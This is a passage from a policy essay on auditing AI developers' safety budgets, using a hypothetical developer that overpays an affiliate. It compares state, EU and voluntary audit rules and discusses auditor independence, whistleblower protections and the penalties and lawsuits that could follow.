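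Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The version the state Senate passed, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job. It does not mention affiliates' records, so C could argue that only D has a duty to hand them over. The act also makes a privately held developer list everyone who owns at least 5% of it. That list would help an auditor start looking for affiliates, but it would not name the other companies those owners control.

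The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a rule on safety resources. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories' management to providing appropriate staff, money and computing power to the people responsible for managing serious risks. The chapter sets no amount, so a developer could call almost any budget appropriate. Signatories must also have independent experts evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

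Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to see that the company fixes any problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 but have set no date for finishing the audits (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). An auditor hired on these terms could find that D's controls worked without asking what they cost or who supplied them.

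Anthropic has committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. The law firm Holland & Knight describes their access to internal systems, training and safety practices as employee-like, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared it with that of supervisors stationed inside large banks. Unlike those supervisors, who have legal powers, the evaluators depend on Anthropic's permission. They are the only auditors discussed here with a planned role in checking computing use, because Anthropic wants them to monitor its estimate of how much research computing goes to safety. They could notice an affiliate's engineer using a safety account on the day it happened, whereas an annual auditor might find only a computing job with an unhelpful name.

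| Rule or practice | Outside check | Safety spending or computing in scope? | Affiliates in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Optional | No | For the revenue threshold |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Optional, but auditors must register | No | No specific rule |
| New York RAISE Act | Optional | No | For the revenue threshold |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | No | For the revenue threshold |
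| EU code of practice | Model evaluations, with exceptions | "Appropriate" resources, no minimum | No specific rule |
| White House accord | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | No | No |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Continuous access | Computing shares, but no announced role in spending | No announced role |

A developer could bring its budget into scope by writing a figure into its own framework. Both California and Illinois can penalize a large developer that fails to comply with its framework, and the Illinois auditor must check whether it has complied. If D's framework included the 20% floor, the auditor would have grounds to ask for the safety accounts, but the risk of an audit and penalties also gives D's lawyers a good reason to leave the floor out.

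### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. It cannot make the fee depend on the result, but it can hire a different auditor the next year. The accord leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*.

A field experiment tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state's regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so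 it cannot show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting factories choose their auditors. Pollution is also easier to recheck than the purpose of a computing job.

A safety regulator could copy this arrangement by assigning auditors and charging developers for them. Illinois already plans to divide the cost of administering its act among large developers, so it could collect auditors' fees the same way.

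Independence rules also have to cover affiliates. The Illinois text bars an auditor if it or the developer has a financial interest in the other. Suppose a firm earns $2 million from auditing D's safety budget and $30 million from advising C. Neither the firm nor D owns any part of the other, but the firm has a strong reason not to question C's prices. California's AB 1405 more broadly bars any financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, which could include the work for C. It also bars auditors from evaluating their own work or assigning anyone who had a major role in the same matter at the developer within the past year.

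Auditors can be independent of a company and still have strong opinions about its work. Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials distrusted many safety reviewers because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. A reviewer who wanted D to slow down might too readily classify a mixed project as capability research. Pairing reviewers with different backgrounds would help reveal such a bias.

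Few firms have all the skills the job needs. Accountants know how to confirm a bank balance or examine a transfer price, but most could not tell whether a training run was safety research. Machine-learning experts can judge the research but usually not the accounts. AB 1405 requires an audit team to have the necessary skills collectively, while Illinois asks for experience with experts in the safety of frontier models. The accountants and machine-learning experts need to review C's bill together so that they do not deduct the excess price of the mislabelled hours twice.

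### Whistleblowers

In surveys of fraud examiners, tips regularly account for more detected frauds than audits do. In D's case, a bookkeeper at S would have known about the loan to P months before any auditor arrived, and a tip from that person could have saved weeks of searching.

The AI laws protect a narrower group. Illinois's special protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only for information about a serious danger or a breach of the act. S's bookkeeper would meet neither condition, although more general whistleblower laws might apply. California's legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections when they amended the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A rule for safety budgets should protect anyone at the developer or its affiliates who handles the money, the computing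 jobs or the research.

The developer's own hotline may not be enough. Illinois requires large developers to offer an anonymous hotline and to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone a report accuses. But if a report accuses D's owner, the owner could have appointed all the other directors who receive it. Employees of D and its affiliates should therefore be able to contact the auditor directly.

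An employee who sends a tip may have seen only one side of a transaction or have a grudge, so the auditor still has to find the payment in S's bank records. The auditor should also avoid asking for a document so specific that the request could reveal the source.

### Objections to access

Developers' most serious objection is that an audit could expose trade secrets, because the people best qualified to review their code may later work for a competitor. The Illinois text lets developers require auditors to work on site and restrict them from copying, keeping or removing material. It also exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests.

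These precautions can make the audit harder to check. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, so an auditor who wanted one audit to satisfy both states might have to keep documents that the developer would not allow off its premises. The developer could store the evidence there in a sealed archive, with an outsider holding the key and a record of any change.

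Customer privacy is easier to protect, because most tests do not require reading what customers typed. If C replaces its customers' names with codes, an outside bank or accountant can confirm that no code stands for an affiliate. Privacy is harder to protect in job samples if safety researchers study real conversations. The developer could remove names before the auditor sees the samples, but this does not always prevent identification.

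An audit takes a larger share of a smaller developer's safety budget. A $5 million audit would take 10% of a $50 million budget but 0.25% of D's, and it would cost D about 1% of the $450 million that it overpaid C. AI Central argues that outside audits and embedded evaluators favour the largest companies, which already have legal and compliance departments. It adds that some developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have no central organisation for an evaluator to join. The revenue threshold in Illinois exempts smaller developers from the annual audit, and a spending floor could do the same.

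BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected to SB 813 on different grounds, calling a separate California framework for verification organisations premature and arguing that other programmes could promote responsible AI without the problems of third-party audits. Conflicting state rules would waste money, and auditors have no settled method for judging whether a computing job was safety work. But a programme run by D would have the same weakness as D's list of affiliates, because D's owner could control what the programme examined.

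### Consequences of a finding

D has claimed $200 million for research that S has not done. How much this costs D depends on which industry's approach the regulator follows:

| Consequence | Where regulators use it | Cost to D of the $200 million shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowance | Regulated utilities, Medicare | D must pay for $200 million of further research to meet the floor |
| Rebate | Health insurance | $200 million |
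| Disallowance plus an equal penalty | Government contracts, for costs the rules expressly forbid | $400 million plus interest |
| Fine per violation | California SB 53 | Up to $1 million |
| Triple damages | False claims for US government money | Up to $600 million plus a penalty for each claim |

A fine of $1 million would hardly matter to D, because P's free use of the $200 million for a year is worth ten times as much. California's legislators considered a maximum of $10 million per violation before lowering it, according to the State Assembly's analysis. Illinois allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, that is up to $300 million, but failing to meet a safety budget is not in itself a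 breach.

Disallowance is the best first response because it applies to honest mistakes as well as fraud, so the regulator does not have to prove intent. The regulator should also require D to spend the missing amount the following year, in addition to that year's floor. If D paid a fine to the treasury instead, the research might never happen. For the same reason, the proposed penalty for Pacific Gas and Electric would have made shareholders fund safety work.

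Making up the shortfall is not enough to deter a developer that expects to escape detection. Suppose auditors catch half of all inflated bills. If D's owner can gain $450 million from C's prices and only has to give it back when caught, the expected gain is still $225 million. To remove it, the total sanction would have to be at least:

gain ÷ chance of detection = $450 million ÷ 0.5 = $900 million

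Applying this to honest mistakes would be harsh, so a regulator could reserve the larger penalties for developers that hid an affiliate, repeated an error after a warning or knowingly made a false report. The US False Claims Act similarly imposes triple damages when somebody knew that a claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out or recklessly disregarded the truth. A private person who brings a successful case can receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. The act covers claims on government money, so it would apply to D only if such money was involved, for example through a federal contract or grant that paid for the research.

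### Enforcing a voluntary pledge

If D had promised to spend 20% on safety but no law required it, no regulator could disallow a cost or order a rebate. Someone would instead have to show that D had misled people or broken another duty.

An auditor can disprove a statement of fact such as "We spent $2.0 billion on safety last year", but "We will spend 20% on safety" is a promise, and breaking it does not prove that D lied when it made it. A claimant would need evidence that D never intended to keep the promise or had no reasonable basis for it, such as an internal budget in which the money was already assigned to another team.

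A false spending report could violate SB 53, which forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The penalty for a large developer is at most $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which would probably protect a developer that had counted mixed research as safety under a definition it had published.

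The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. The FTC would have to show that customers cared about D's safety budget when they chose its products. It may struggle to recover money, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that it could not use its most convenient method of getting refunds, but it can still order a company to stop and seek penalties if the company disobeys. State attorneys general have similar consumer laws, some of which allow fines for a first offence.

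Investors can sue over a false statement if it was important to their decision and they lost money because of it. Under the main US anti-fraud rule, they must also show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. If the false statement was in the documents for a public share offering, investors who bought shares in that offering do not have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. A legal protection that covers many companies' forecasts does not apply to initial public offerings, so a developer should be careful about putting a safety pledge in its prospectus.

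Loss may be the hardest part for shareholders to prove, because D's profits rise if it spends less on safety than it promised. Their case would be stronger if the share price fell when the truth came out. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not have to prove that investors lost money. In 2024, it fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about how they used AI.

When the money went to an affiliate, minority shareholders can also sue without relying on any safety pledge, by arguing that the controlling owner made D overpay C. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, the owner may have to prove that the deal was fair, unless independent directors or the other shareholders properly approved it. If the shareholders won, C's excess profit of $450 million could go back to D, but D would not have to spend it on safety.
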